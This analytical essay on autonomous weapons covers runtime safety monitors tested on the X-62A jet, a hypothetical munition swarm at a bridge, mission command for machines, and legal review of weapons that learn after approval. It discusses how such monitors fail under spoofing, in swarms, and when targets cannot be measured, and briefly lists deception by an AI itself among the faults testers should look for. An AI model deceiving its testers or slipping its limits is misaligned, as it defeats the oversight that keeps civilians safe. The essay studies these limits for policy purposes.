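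In September 2024, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues tested a monitor based on control barrier functions on the same aircraft (*Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026). A human pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. In one test the pilot tried to climb above 22,700 feet and then dive below 18,700 feet, and the monitor prevented both. Over 14 scenarios in five flights, the monitor kept the jet inside its altitude limits and out of forbidden airspace. The jet did exceed its g-force limit by fractions of a g, because the monitor capped the command sent to the controls and the jet overshot that command.

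Neither of these X-62A tests flew a learned controller under such a monitor. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reports a simulated test of that combination, in which a neural network flew a model of the X-62A. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the real aircraft's trials lack real-world sensors, contested environments and uncooperative opponents. So we can learn much more from the flights about enforcing position limits than about enforcing limits that depend on recognising an enemy.

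### What the limits cost in flight

Singletary and colleagues reported that their monitor began to intervene relatively far above the altitude floor, so the pilot lost some freedom in airspace that was still safe. When the pilot kept pushing against the limits, the jet bobbed up and down because control passed rapidly between pilot and monitor. A more forceful monitor would have smoothed this out but left the pilot with less control. In some tests the aircraft also lost speed rapidly. The g-force limit was 4 g, less than half of what the student over Arizona was pulling.

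Auto GCAS had to meet a strict standard on interference. In a 1995 study, pilots flew at the ground at many angles and speeds and triggered a recovery when they became uncomfortable. Engineers concluded from the results that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it started with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Commanders might likewise loosen a weapon's limits, widening the permitted area or lengthening the timer, after a few munitions held fire on real tanks.

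These drawbacks affect handling and trust. Neither project measured how many fights an aircraft's limits would cause it to lose, or how many targets a weapon's limits would cause it to miss, so a rough figure for the bridge has to be calculated.

### A third policy for the bridge

The commander could let all twelve munitions follow the column on any road but make them hold fire on the village road. If the column is equally likely to take any of four roads, they can attack it 75% of the time. The limit doesn't reduce the 2 bits of uncertainty about where they go, but it keeps them from striking the village.

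The commander could also get 75% without any adaptability, by posting four munitions on each of the three open roads. Letting the munitions follow the column still has an advantage, because all twelve arrive together. If stopping the column takes at least three hits and each munition has an even chance of hitting, four munitions succeed 31% of the time and twelve succeed 98% of the time.

| | Four wait on each open road | All follow, no limit | All follow, hold fire on the village road |
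|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about where they go | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Chance of catching the column | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| Munitions that attack it | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Chance of stopping it | 23% | 98% | 74% |
| Chance of a strike in the village | 0% | 25% | 0% |

Munitions that adapt are about three times as likely to stop the armoured column as munitions that wait, and the village is equally safe with either. This is the best argument for bounded autonomy. Insisting on predictable behaviour would mean choosing the munitions that wait (the table's first column), which would give up most of the chance of stopping the armour and make the village no safer.

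The limit itself lowers the chance of success by 24 percentage points, which is acceptable if no option with a smaller loss would protect the village. Holding fire only among the houses, and attacking if the column reaches open fields before the bridge, would lower it much less.

The limit becomes a greater disadvantage if the enemy learns of it and sends the column through the village. Staff can keep the map secret or change it between missions, but the enemy can easily guess a rule that always protects villages. Commanders who obey the law already face this problem with ordinary weapons.

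### What a monitor cannot measure

The case for initiative within fixed limits assumes that the weapons obey their limits perfectly and that the limits protect the right people. A monitor can enforce a limit only if it can measure how close the weapon is to breaking it. It can do this for position, altitude, time and number of shots, but not for whether a vehicle is civilian. No sensor measures civilian status, and no one can write down a function that falls steadily to zero as a target becomes less military. If a recognition system supplied that measurement, the monitor would be only as trustworthy as the recognition system.

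In the bridge example, the munitions will never strike the village, but they might strike a tractor on one of the open roads. The monitor does not prevent this, so the commander still has to judge that risk before launch.

Engineers can answer that limiting where a munition can go often serves to limit whom it can hit. If no civilians are on the three open roads, a munition that stays on those roads cannot hit any civilians. But if a refugee convoy turned onto one of them after launch, it would be inside the permitted area, and a monitor working as designed would not stop the munitions from attacking the convoy.

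### When the munition does not know where it is

Auto GCAS relies on GPS, as AFRL notes, and on a digital terrain database. The munitions at the bridge would face jamming, which can block satellite navigation as well as the radio link. The 2012 version of the Pentagon's autonomy directive, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, already listed jamming, spoofing and decoys among the possible causes of failure. Spoofing, or sending false signals, is worse than jamming because a munition can detect that it has lost its position but may not detect that its position is wrong.

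Suppose a jammed munition falls back on its own motion sensors, and its position error grows by up to 100 metres a minute. After ten minutes it could be a kilometre from its calculated position. For the guarantee about the village to hold, it must hold fire whenever its calculated position is within a kilometre of the houses. If one of the open roads lies entirely within that distance, the munitions can no longer attack there, and the chance of catching the column drops from 75% to 50%. A munition that matched camera images to landmarks could correct the error, but enforcing its limit would then depend on image recognition.

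A weapon also needs to respond to failure differently from Auto GCAS, the system that saved the student pilot. Its developers ranked three requirements in order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. If a sensor that supports Auto GCAS fails, the monitor does not intervene, because a false recovery might kill a pilot who was flying safely. For a weapon, that order is dangerous. A munition whose monitor can no longer determine its position should lose its permission to attack, even though this gives the enemy a way to disarm it. An army that values the mission more will be tempted to do the opposite, and nobody could tell which choice it had made by watching the munition fly without jamming.

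### Limits in a swarm

Monitors can conflict even within a single machine. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft with one monitor to prevent it from hitting the ground and another to prevent it from crossing a boundary. If both dangers arise at once, the aircraft may avoid the ground first and cross the boundary in the process. Designers can build one combined monitor that looks for a manoeuvre satisfying both limits, but this costs much more and takes longer.

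Twelve munitions are harder to monitor than one. Each one's fallback is to turn and circle, but two munitions turning away from the village side by side might collide, so whether one has a safe way out depends on what the other does. A monitor would have to track the whole swarm together. Singletary and colleagues describe one aircraft with eight variables, so twelve would need 96, and the swarm would contain 66 pairs that might collide. Hobbs and colleagues cite monitors on multi-robot systems, including the Robotarium, a swarm of laboratory robots that researchers can operate remotely, but the munitions would have to share their positions despite the jamming to be monitored this way. Staff could avoid much of the difficulty by giving each munition its own altitude.

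Some limits on individual munitions also hold for the whole swarm, but others do not. If no munition may strike the village, the swarm cannot strike it either. But suppose the commander judges that one explosion near a farmhouse by one of the open roads would be acceptable and twelve would not. All twelve munitions could dive at the same tank beside the house while each stayed within its own limits. Individual limits would also fail to stop a feedback loop in which one munition mistakes a tractor for a target and the error spreads to the rest, because each munition would be attacking an apparently permitted target on a permitted road.

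To prevent this, the commander needs a limit on the group, such as no more than three strikes near the farmhouse. The munitions could enforce it by counting one another's attacks, but only if their signals got through. Without signals, staff would have to decide before launch which three munitions may strike there. The other nine would hold fire there even if the first three missed, so the swarm would lose some of the concentrated fire that justified letting the munitions follow the column.

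## Whether a machine can be commanded like a human subordinate

A lieutenant whose first three anti-tank teams had missed near the farmhouse would wonder whether the commander still wanted the three-strike limit, but the munitions would apply it regardless. Mission command depends on subordinates who can ask this question and usually answer it as the commander would. Military writers disagree about whether a machine can do this, and some doubt that armies should always want one that can.

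### Seven principles applied to weapons

In *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), US Air Force major Curtis Michael argues that mission command suits these weapons well. Commanders already delegate under uncertainty, he reasons, and every American service accepts mission command, so the weapons should fit a method that officers know. He examines the seven principles of mission command and finds that trust connects them.

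Trust between people grows with time and shared experience. Michael therefore expects a weapon that works beside a person to earn trust more easily, while a weapon that nobody can correct after launch needs far more testing. Competence comes from testing and training the machine, and shared understanding from a clear exchange of information between machines and people. The principle of risk acceptance changes more, because an army that sends machines puts fewer soldiers at risk. Michael expects commanders to think more about civilian deaths and escalation as a result. They use mission orders and statements of intent to express how much of that risk they accept, which determines how much initiative the weapon gets.

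In a survey cited by Michael, American troops who direct air strikes considered drones riskier and less trustworthy than crewed aircraft, but those with more experience of drones were more likely to prefer them. Remote pilots flew those drones, however, so the survey is weak evidence about trust in a weapon that picks its own targets.

Michael's scheme is a good checklist for a commander, but it changes the meaning of some principles. The Army's manual means trust and understanding between people, which Michael replaces with the commander's confidence in a weapon and the data on a network. Neither gives the commander a subordinate who can tell when the plan no longer serves its purpose. Michael partly concedes this, noting that some guidance is hard to program and that a person's spoken acknowledgement of an order seems preferable to a blinking green light.

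*Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control* (Bunker, 2020) is more doubtful about how far machines can cooperate within mission command. According to the Association of the United States Army (AUSA), which published the paper, Robert Bunker points out that no military theorist imagined armed robots, so mission command is "solely focused on humans waging war". Bunker adds that machines do not understand honour, integrity or self-sacrifice. A munition that explodes on impact may need something like the restraint that honour gives a soldier, even if it has little need for courage.

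Army engineers have tried to include robots anyway, through a programme that U.S. Indo-Pacific Command says would bring them into the "intent, trust and understanding cycle" so that soldiers need not spend most of their attention operating them. In a 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, a former commander of airmen at Fort Meade argues that AI agents can receive intent. The former commander reached this view at home, after failing at first and then refining the method. The essay also mentions a British officer who suggested promoting a robot to corporal, with people under its command.

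Commanding a machine like a human subordinate is more plausible than it was in 2020, because software can now turn a written statement of purpose into its own steps. But someone experimenting at home can see that an agent has misread an instruction and try again, while the commander at the bridge gets one attempt and may never learn what went wrong.

The June 2026 memorandum that ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous systems to "respect the chain of command". A machine could meet that requirement just by obeying, but mission command requires more of a subordinate.

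### Intent that changes during the fight

Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy, doubts that commanders can state their intent fully enough for a machine. In *Artificial Intelligence versus mission command*, he expects machines to act too fast for superiors to manage how the machines interpret orders. People often make the opposite complaint, that satellite links threaten mission command by letting generals and politicians interfere in small battles. Payne is sceptical of this because senior commanders have limited attention.

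Commanders could require the machine to wait for approval, but this would sacrifice its speed and give the enemy a communications link to attack. They could instead state the goals and rules beforehand. Payne objects that people often discover what they want, and how hard they will fight for it, only as events unfold. A commander may believe that a bridge is worth almost any damage until the first house burns. The commander could then send a new order if the radio still worked. Payne concludes that a commander's intent may not cover every possibility, but he opposes a ban on autonomous weapons because he thinks adversaries would not cooperate.

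Like a machine, a lieutenant without a radio cannot know that the commander has had second thoughts. Payne's argument therefore shows that a commander's intent is incomplete for any subordinate. Machines are at a greater disadvantage if they have less to fill the gaps with.

In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, James Johnson (2022), a lecturer in strategic studies at Aberdeen, draws on the US Air Force colonel John Boyd, who described decisions as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. In the orienting step, people use their culture, experience and new information to make sense of what they observe. Johnson argues that junior leaders who share an outlook with their commanders can read a situation and act without being told. Trust and unspoken communication reduce the need for detailed orders, but software that only speeds up the loop does not provide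 them.

Johnson also worries about the remaining human subordinates. With AI, generals can see distant fights in detail and are tempted to take over small decisions, so junior officers get less practice in judgement and fewer chances to object. Johnson's example of what armies could lose is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 rejected a false automated warning of a nuclear attack, triggered by sunlight on clouds.

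Much of this concerns software that advises officers, not munitions out of contact with their operators. Johnson's picture of AI as narrow and unable to cope with novelty is also out of date. The point about shared outlook holds up better, because a machine may work out sensible steps from an order without accounting for what the person who gave it would find unthinkable.

*The Agentic Database and Military Command*, a recent publication from the US National Defense University's Institute for National Strategic Studies, takes a position closer to Johnson's than to Michael's. It argues that the commercial model, with autonomous agents as the main drivers, is "fundamentally inappropriate" for military command. Human commanders are valuable partly because they can slow things down, whereas systems built for speed may react to one another until nobody can follow or control the escalation.

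### When delegation is the mistake

All these writers treat decentralised command as worth keeping. In *The Trouble with Mission Command* (2017), Andrew Hill, then a professor at the Army War College, and Heath Niemi, an Army colonel, say they think the US Army is wrong to treat it as the best way to command in general. They point out that the Macedonian phalanx and the Roman maniple worked only because their soldiers held formation and did not make independent decisions. Whether central control or delegation works better has depended on the technology, the setting and the enemy.

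Hill and Niemi distinguish knowing what is happening from understanding why it is happening and what to do about it. Sensors and networks make the first easy, but good judgement remains rare. Most officers are about average, so delegating every decision to the person on the spot often gives it to one of them. Hill and Niemi would give each decision to whoever can make the best choice in time for it to matter, an approach they call flexive command. It is based on four questions, about the speed and nature of the decisions, the difficulty of the problem, the drawbacks of communicating, and the political consequences of failure.

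In the bridge example, the munitions have seconds to react and no radio link, which favours letting them decide. Finding a column on one of four roads is simple, but deciding whether to fire among houses is hard and has grave consequences, which favours a senior human. Flexive command would therefore let the munitions choose the road and have a person decide before launch whether they may fire in the village. The engineers propose something close to this, though Hill and Niemi reach it by considering who understands what. INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* similarly asks armies to specify which functions of a system are autonomous and within what limits, because autonomy in some functions does not make the whole system autonomous.

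Hill and Niemi also expect automation to move human control to higher levels of command, because robots that coordinate at machine speed leave a local officer no time to intervene, and an intervention might disrupt their coordination. Payne expects power to move down to the machine. Both could happen at once, and the local officer would then lose decisions both to higher-level people, who would decide earlier, and to machines, which would make the choices in the moment.

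Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, show how far command had already become centralised without autonomous weapons. When the German 7th Panzer Division invaded France in 1940, its superiors lacked the technology to control it in detail. In 2003, the whole chain of command could watch the US 1st Marine Division advance through Iraq, so its commander had freedom only because his superiors chose to allow it. Simonetti and Tripodi expect AI to speed up observation and action while decisions become more centralised, and they worry that leaders will treat software as an oracle and ignore experienced staff.

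A paper summarised by the US Air Force's Air University likewise warns that armies may sacrifice mission command on the "altar of speed and efficiency" once everyone sees the same data. But this prediction holds only if the network works. When the network is jammed, headquarters is as blind as it was in 1940, and the force it cannot contact may now consist of machines.

### Soldiers are unpredictable too

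The paratroopers scattered across Sicily acted unpredictably, yet no state requires its soldiers to pass a weapons review. If armies may send unpredictable people into battle, it seems inconsistent to forbid unpredictable machines that would break the law no more often than soldiers do.

In *Autonomous weapons systems* (2016), the American law professor Geoffrey Corn calls soldiers autonomous weapon systems, because a soldier with a rifle reasons independently about whom to attack. No training can reproduce everything that happens in battle, so no army can be certain that its soldiers will obey the law. Corn argues that using them is lawful anyway, because the law gives armies grounds for confidence in how soldiers will use their judgement.

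Soldiers do not go through weapons review because armies check and shape them in other ways for as long as they serve. Additional Protocol I requires armed forces to have a responsible command and a disciplinary system that enforces the law. Commanders train soldiers, influence the habits of their units, and punish misconduct, and the law of command responsibility gives them a strong reason to do so. Civilians who accompany an army to support it may become prisoners of war if captured, but they have no right to fight. Corn attributes this to their being outside the system of command and discipline.

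A commander can do almost none of this with a weapon. Corn compares it to a replacement sent straight from basic training into combat without training with the unit. Even that soldier would start absorbing the unit's culture on arrival, whereas the commander must take the weapon's judgement largely on faith. Corn concludes that lawful conduct must be assured mainly through design and procurement rather than through training and command.

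Officials buying a weapon would first have to define its task and purpose precisely. An army would then have to keep the weapon to its intended tasks, just as it tries not to send a unit trained for intense combat on a peacekeeping mission. The state would set standards of lawful performance, and lawyers who understood the software would check the weapon against them before any unit received it.

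Corn wants those standards to require more confidence than an army has in a trained soldier. Faults in human judgement can stay hidden until someone dies, as with Robert Bales, the US Army staff sergeant who murdered 16 Afghan villagers in 2012. Experts can inspect software, and Corn expected them to be able to "debug" it to a much higher degree of certainty. That now looks optimistic for large neural networks, though testers can at least run a fixed version of a program thousands of times. Corn's other reason, which is sounder, is that commanders cannot correct a weapon's judgement in the field, so they need more assurance before they receive the weapon.

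Corn would also make the officials who approve a weapon criminally responsible for violations that result from a plainly inadequate checking process. He calls this procurement responsibility and admits that the existing doctrine of command responsibility does not support it, because procurement officials rarely command anyone. His proposal would give prosecutors someone to pursue when an officer has reasonably trusted an approved weapon. But several officials may have shared the decision years earlier, with a different war in mind, and a court would have to determine what they could have foreseen.

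Responsibility can't move entirely to procurement, however. Engineers can make sure the munitions stay within mapped limits, but only the commander at the bridge knows where people are living today and how much the bridge matters. Corn was writing about future machines that reason much as people do, whose commanders would do little except launch them. Commanders have more responsibility when a weapon's limits are adjustable.

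Corn also doubts that officers will want weapons they cannot influence, since mission command relies on a relationship with subordinates. He calls this a possible Achilles heel. Jamming has weakened this argument since 2016, because the alternative to an autonomous weapon may now be a jammed drone that does nothing.

### What a soldier has that a munition lacks

Critics of the comparison point first to background knowledge. Nimitz's letter before Midway could be short because the two admirals already knew what an aircraft carrier was worth and what losing one would mean. A lieutenant at the bridge knows, without an order, that a white sheet hanging from a window may mean surrender and that a crowd around a cart may be a funeral. Engineers can teach a machine to recognise many such things, but the commander cannot easily find out which ones it has missed. The commander can skip most of these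 checks with a lieutenant, who has had years of similar training and an ordinary human upbringing.

Soldiers can also ask questions or refuse, as when Sherman wrote back to Grant and Petrov rejected the warning. A munition can hold fire when its confidence falls below a set level, but this covers only the kinds of doubt its designers expected. Giving it wider freedom to refuse would make its behaviour harder to predict, but would not add to the places it might strike. An army worried about effects can therefore safely give a machine more freedom to hold fire than to shoot. Holding fire can still harm the mission, and sometimes other people, if the column goes on to shell a town beyond the bridge.

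Another difference is that the threat of a court martial restrains some soldiers but cannot restrain a machine. Engineers may be able to correct the machine's software instead, which is more dependable than frightening people. But if the villagers' relatives want someone to answer for what happened, correcting the software does nothing for them. Corn's proposal is one attempt to ensure that someone is held responsible.

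Soldiers also differ from one another, whereas copies of a program share their faults, as Scharre stressed. Hill and Niemi argue that differences in judgement undermine coordination but help when nobody knows the answer. In Normandy in 1944, one American soldier thought of fitting tanks with a device to break through hedgerows. A local commander let him try it, and it soon became standard.

An army of identical machines would lose the advantage of soldiers thinking independently, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose thick smoke hides the road, and each soldier has a 10% chance of thinking of a way to find the column. If twelve soldiers think independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%. Twelve munitions running the same program, which has a 10% chance of coping with such smoke, will probably all succeed or all fail, so the chance that at least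 one succeeds stays close to 10%. Once someone solves the problem, though, engineers can give every munition the solution before the next mission, which is much quicker than retraining an army.

### Writing the intent down before launch

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt proposes a way to command machines that will be out of contact. She adapts the advance care directive, in which people record the medical treatment they would want if they later became unable to decide. A commander would work out an advance control directive for an autonomous system before sending it out of contact, and would be accountable for what it did under that directive.

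People cannot hurry deliberation much, so Devitt wants them to do it before battle, with lawyers, engineers and experienced officers. They would run the system in simulation, slowing down fast operations and speeding up slow ones until a person could judge each decision. The resulting directive would describe the weapon, the conditions it needs and the missions it may perform. It would set out the legal obligations, the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for which functions. It would also cover safety, damaged equipment and the records needed for a later investigation.

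Devitt expects these directives to be very different from orders to people. Human subordinates need room to interpret an order, while a machine needs many more options and authorised paths spelled out. The directives would therefore be almost the reverse of Nimitz's letter. But the simulation could partly serve the purpose of Sherman's reply, because Devitt wants staff to use it to verify that the system has received its orders and interprets them properly. The commander could watch simulated munitions meet the column on the village road before launching any real ones.

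Devitt acknowledges that medical directives have helped some patients, but that there is a great deal of evidence they have little effect on the outcomes that matter. Illness changes quickly, and no conversation covers every combination of disease and treatment. Devitt thinks armies should take this as a warning. She hopes machines will be easier to direct because people can limit what they do, and because a machine cannot change its mind or depart from its authorised actions.

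That is only partly reassuring, because care directives also fail when circumstances change. A doctor or relative can see that a directive does not fit the case and ask what the patient would have wanted. No one does this for the munition, so its obedience becomes a weakness in the cases the commander overlooked. Devitt's comparison also leaves a moral difference, since patients make these choices about their own bodies, while the commander at the bridge makes them about villagers who have not consented.

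### The directive for the village road

The commander at the bridge could simply tell a lieutenant to avoid excessive civilian harm, but the munitions cannot count the people inside a house or decide how many deaths the bridge is worth. The commander has to make that judgement and turn it into instructions about places, times and objects that the munitions can detect. Even if the commander decides that no attack among the houses would be lawful, the directive would still have to cover what happens around them.

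| What happens | What the commander could order beforehand | What a lieutenant might do as well |
|---|---|---|
| The column drives through the village | Follow it and attack in the fields before the bridge | Warn the villagers |
| It stops among the houses | Wait until the time limit, then come down in a chosen field | Work out whether it is refuelling or digging in |
| Half of it takes an open road | Attack that half | Judge which half matters more |
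| Tractors leave the village among the tanks | Hold fire if another vehicle is within a set distance | Look at who is driving them |
| Someone has already blown up the bridge | Hold fire if the cameras show it has gone | Realise that the attack has lost its purpose, even if nobody mentioned this case |

Each order in the table's middle column is reasonable, but it helps only if the commander thought of the case and the munitions can recognise it. The last row is the hardest test of intent. Munitions without that instruction would attack the enemy column even after the attack no longer mattered, and a simulation would reveal the mistake only if someone had thought to remove the bridge from it.

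The number of cases also doubles with each yes-or-no fact that affects the right action. Six such facts give 64 combinations, and a commander with ten minutes has about nine seconds for each. Staff would therefore have to write most of the directive weeks earlier, as standard orders for attacks near villages, and leave the commander to add the map, the time limit and any exceptions. This is workable, but the commander may merely tick boxes, a danger Devitt notes among people making grave decisions in medicine.

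No directive will cover everything, so its most important line is the instruction for cases it doesn't list. Under Army doctrine, a lieutenant who is in doubt and out of contact should act within the commander's intent. That works for someone who shares the commander's understanding of what the attack is for and what it must not do. The munitions don't share that understanding, so the commander should order them to hold fire in any situation the directive doesn't cover. Some columns that a good lieutenant would have stopped would then reach the bridge, but the villagers would be much less likely to die because of something the commander overlooked.

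## Legal review of a weapon that changes after approval

A commander who writes a directive for the munitions at the bridge assumes they will behave like the ones that engineers tested and lawyers approved. That assumption stays safe for decades with an artillery shell, but it could be false ten minutes after launch if the munitions learn in the field. Lawyers have not agreed on how far an approval still applies once a weapon's behavior has changed.

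### How a review works

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". The state's own officials decide this, no outside body checks their decision, and the state need not publish it.

More than 170 states are party to the Protocol, but far fewer have a regular procedure for reviewing weapons. Sweden and the United States set theirs up in 1974, three years before states adopted the Protocol. The United States never joined it and reviews its weapons as a matter of national policy. Australia, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway also have established procedures. According to the United Nations transcript of the September meeting in Geneva, Ukraine pointed out that some states outside the Protocol review weapons effectively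 while some parties have no procedure.

The reviewer is usually a lawyer who works for the armed forces. In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services in Britain's Royal Air Force, explains that reviewers normally judge a weapon in its "intended circumstances of use". They receive test reports and other information about the weapon. They need not consider uses the armed forces do not plan, but if the plans change, the armed forces need new legal advice.

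A reviewer of the bridge munitions would work through roughly these questions:

1. Does a treaty ban this kind of weapon? States have banned blinding lasers, for example, and weapons that injure mainly with fragments X-rays cannot detect. An ordinary anti-tank warhead is neither.
2. Would it cause unnecessary suffering, meaning worse injuries to enemy soldiers than its military purpose justifies? Armies have used similar warheads for decades, so probably not.
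3. Is it indiscriminate by nature? Here the software matters, because the reviewer has to know whether the munitions can tell armoured vehicles from other traffic.
4. Under what conditions would its use be lawful? The reviewer might allow the munitions only in open country, in clear weather and for thirty minutes at a time.

The reviewer can then reject the munitions or approve them, with or without conditions. Boothby writes that commanders are entitled to assume that the weapons their state issues are lawful, within any limits set by the review or the instructions for use. An officer with ten minutes before launch therefore still has to judge the particular attack but need not repeat the reviewer's work.

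This division of labour depends on the weapon staying the same. Testers fire a few hundred shells, and the reviewer applies the results to the next hundred thousand because the factory makes them alike. Frozen software suits this method even better because its copies are identical. If a weapon learns in the field, the reviewer's file no longer describes the weapon in use, and the commander's assumption is unsupported.

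### What a reviewer can decide about opaque software

Frozen software may still be opaque, and Boothby asks whether good test results are enough when nobody knows how it reaches its answers. It may have given the right answers for the wrong reasons, as the recogniser that relied on snow would in every winter test, and the same reasoning could later produce a disastrous mistake.

Some of the reviewer's questions are no harder when the software is opaque. Whether a treaty bans the munition and what its warhead does to people do not depend on how the software recognises tanks. The reviewer can also compare the test results with a standard, if someone has set one. Boothby expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and to set the level they require according to what a system does and how bad its mistakes would be. National policy would set the thresholds, testers would measure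 each system, and the reviewer would apply the result. Boothby suggests that, on a scale of zero to ten, a decision to use a nuclear weapon might require a ten, and most military uses of force a high or very high score.

There is still no agreed way to place a weapon on that scale, and no legal method for deciding how many wrongly struck tractors per thousand attacks are acceptable. Boothby is right to treat that decision as a matter of national policy, because a lawyer who made it alone would be making policy in a file that few people read.

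Boothby says testers should have a complete list of whatever might cause an AI system to perform badly, including bias, a misread task, hacking, corrupted software and deception by the AI itself, and should test for all of it. No one has such a list for a large neural network. Boothby notes that a system can do its task wrongly while working exactly as its designers intended, so a search for faults would miss some errors. Boothby also wants testers to check that the system reliably alerts its operator when something is wrong. The munitions at the bridge have no link to an operator, so they would have to hold fire instead.

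Boothby also asks about several AI systems that use one another's outputs. People might be able to explain each system separately but not their combined output. So a reviewer who approved a single munition on good evidence would still need tests of all twelve together before approving the swarm.

Even when a munition's software is opaque, a careful reviewer could still determine how many times the tested version struck the wrong objects in the planned conditions, and whether that meets the national standard. This seems a reasonable basis for approval with tight conditions. But the reviewer could not tell from it why the software got its answers right, or how a later version would perform.

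### Approving software that does not exist yet

*Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (Hua, 2020) makes a sympathetic legal case for weapons that learn in use. With reinforcement learning, a machine can continue training during use, adjusting its own parameters where it operates. Hua thinks such a machine would cope much better with uncertain surroundings. Its behavior would also be hard to predict beforehand and explain afterwards.

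Hua denies that this makes it unlawful. IHL obliges armies to take constant care to spare civilians, but Hua finds it far from clear that this duty requires any minimum of human control over a learning weapon. Requiring a person to approve each attack, or to always be able to override the machine, might even lead to more civilian deaths if the machine's judgement were better than the person's. Hua adopts the legal scholar Alan Schuller's test of whether it is reasonably predictable that the weapon will comply with IHL. If it is, the law requires no further human control during the mission.

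Engineers can program many learning systems to maximise the chance of achieving a chosen goal, and one day that goal might be to minimise civilian harm. Hua argues that the principle of military necessity would then require armies to make compliance as predictable as they can, rather than just reasonably predictable.

Schuller's test has the advantage of concerning effects, so a weapon could pass it while taking a route nobody expected. However, it is difficult for a reviewer to apply to munitions that learn. Trial results for frozen munitions are evidence about the software that will fly, but for learning munitions they are evidence about the first version only, so the reviewer also needs some reason to believe that whatever the munitions learn will leave them lawful.

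Hua's example of what learning can do is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go by playing against itself. But it learned before its matches, so DeepMind could test the finished program, and the game had fixed rules and a clear winner. A munition that has exploded cannot send the others data on whether it hit a tank, a decoy or a tractor. None of them can detect whether anyone in a nearby house died, so they cannot learn to minimise that harm. AlphaGo Zero is therefore a better argument for learning in the laboratory than for learning after deployment.

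Lundgren and Wood take the opposite view of such weapons. They write that systems able to learn in real time "almost certainly" cannot go through the testing armies need before they may field a weapon. They cite a small literature, including a 2023 article by Tim McFarland and Zena Assaad on legal reviews of "in situ" learning, the lawyers' usual term for in-field learning. This claim seems right for target recognition but too strong for other functions. For example, if a munition can relearn how to steer with a damaged wing, testers can damage the wing in many ways and check that the munition stays inside its permitted area.

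### Banning in-field learning

The simplest option for reviewers is to refuse any weapon whose way of recognising targets can change after approval. They would then have to accept that decoys may keep fooling the weapons they approve until someone sends an update.

A ban also needs careful drafting, because it is hard to separate learning from remembering. Suppose a munition with frozen software records observations during its mission and shares them with other munitions. "The object at this crossroads is a decoy" is a fact about one place, but "vehicles with cold engines are decoys" works as a new rule for choosing targets, even though no software parameter has changed. The manufacturer could still truthfully say that the software was frozen. The ban would have to cover any stored information that changes what kinds of object the weapon will attack. An inspector would have to examine what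 the weapon can record as well as whether its software can be rewritten, which is harder than checking for a switch that turns learning off.

### Reviewing each change

A state could instead treat a changed weapon as a new one and review it again. Lawyers already do this with ordinary weapons. For example, a new kind of bullet for a rifle may raise new questions about the injuries it causes. It is hard to decide which changes should require a new review.

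In Geneva in September 2026, states debated which changes to an autonomous weapon should require a legal review. The draft before them had one clause on reviewing new weapons and another on reviewing weapons that had undergone a "substantial" change. According to the United Nations transcript, Mexico shared the concerns of Belgium and others about that word. Mozambique thought "material" would be clearer, and Britain said that materiality was more familiar to legal reviewers. Britain proposed that states review any modification with a material impact on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects.

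Some delegations wanted to drop the clause on modifications or merge it with the one on new weapons. Ukraine replied that the two clauses served different purposes and called the one on modifications an important safeguard. Spain, Peru and Panama also wanted to keep it. The next day, according to the United Nations transcript, the chair presented a revised draft that used "material" throughout, because "substantially" was unhelpfully ambiguous. The previous December's draft had used "significantly" in its rule on weapons that modify their own mission parameters.

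The choice of word matters because "substantial" suggests a big change, while lawyers usually call a change "material" if it could affect the decision. Engineers might rewrite half of a munition's flight software without changing what it may strike. They might also change only the confidence threshold for an attack and double the number of tractors the munition hits. Only the second change should concern a reviewer. The British wording refers to functions and effects, so it would also cover the munition that stores data about cold engines.

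A series of small changes could still go unreviewed. Suppose engineers send out thirty updates, and each changes how the software classifies a different 1% of a set of test images. No single update looks material, but the last version classifies 30% of the images differently from the version the lawyers reviewed. Engineers can avoid this by comparing each update with the last reviewed version instead of the previous update. The British wording does not specify which comparison to make.

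The rule also works only if somebody notices the change and judges it. This is possible with an update, because engineers write it and can test it before any unit installs it. When a jammed munition changes its own software, the people who could judge the change do not know it has happened. Taken strictly, a duty to review material changes would forbid the munition to attack until a lawyer had examined the new version. No lawyer could do that during the flight, so the duty would amount to a ban on in-flight learning about targets. A state could avoid that conclusion by arguing that its lawyers had approved the munition's ability to learn as part of the weapon, so nobody had modified anything. The experts who now have two years to draft an instrument ought to settle this in the text.

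### Ten days for a review

Repeated reviews also take time, and governments at war or preparing for it want them done faster. On 28 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a memorandum to speed up the use of weapons against drones. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports that the memorandum targets slow approvals of radio frequencies and arduous safety reviews, among other things. According to the department's announcement, carried by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, legal reviews of these weapons should generally take no more than ten days once the reviewer has the necessary information. Different parts of the department are to share completed reviews.

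Ten days may be enough to review this kind of weapon. Most counter-drone weapons attack small aircraft with nobody on board, and the questions about banned weapons and unnecessary suffering will often have quick answers. The ten days begin only when the information arrives, so a reviewer can still insist on proper tests first. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that equipment that is not a weapon, such as a passive sensor, will not need an extensive legal review. The memorandum does not authorise anyone to break the law.

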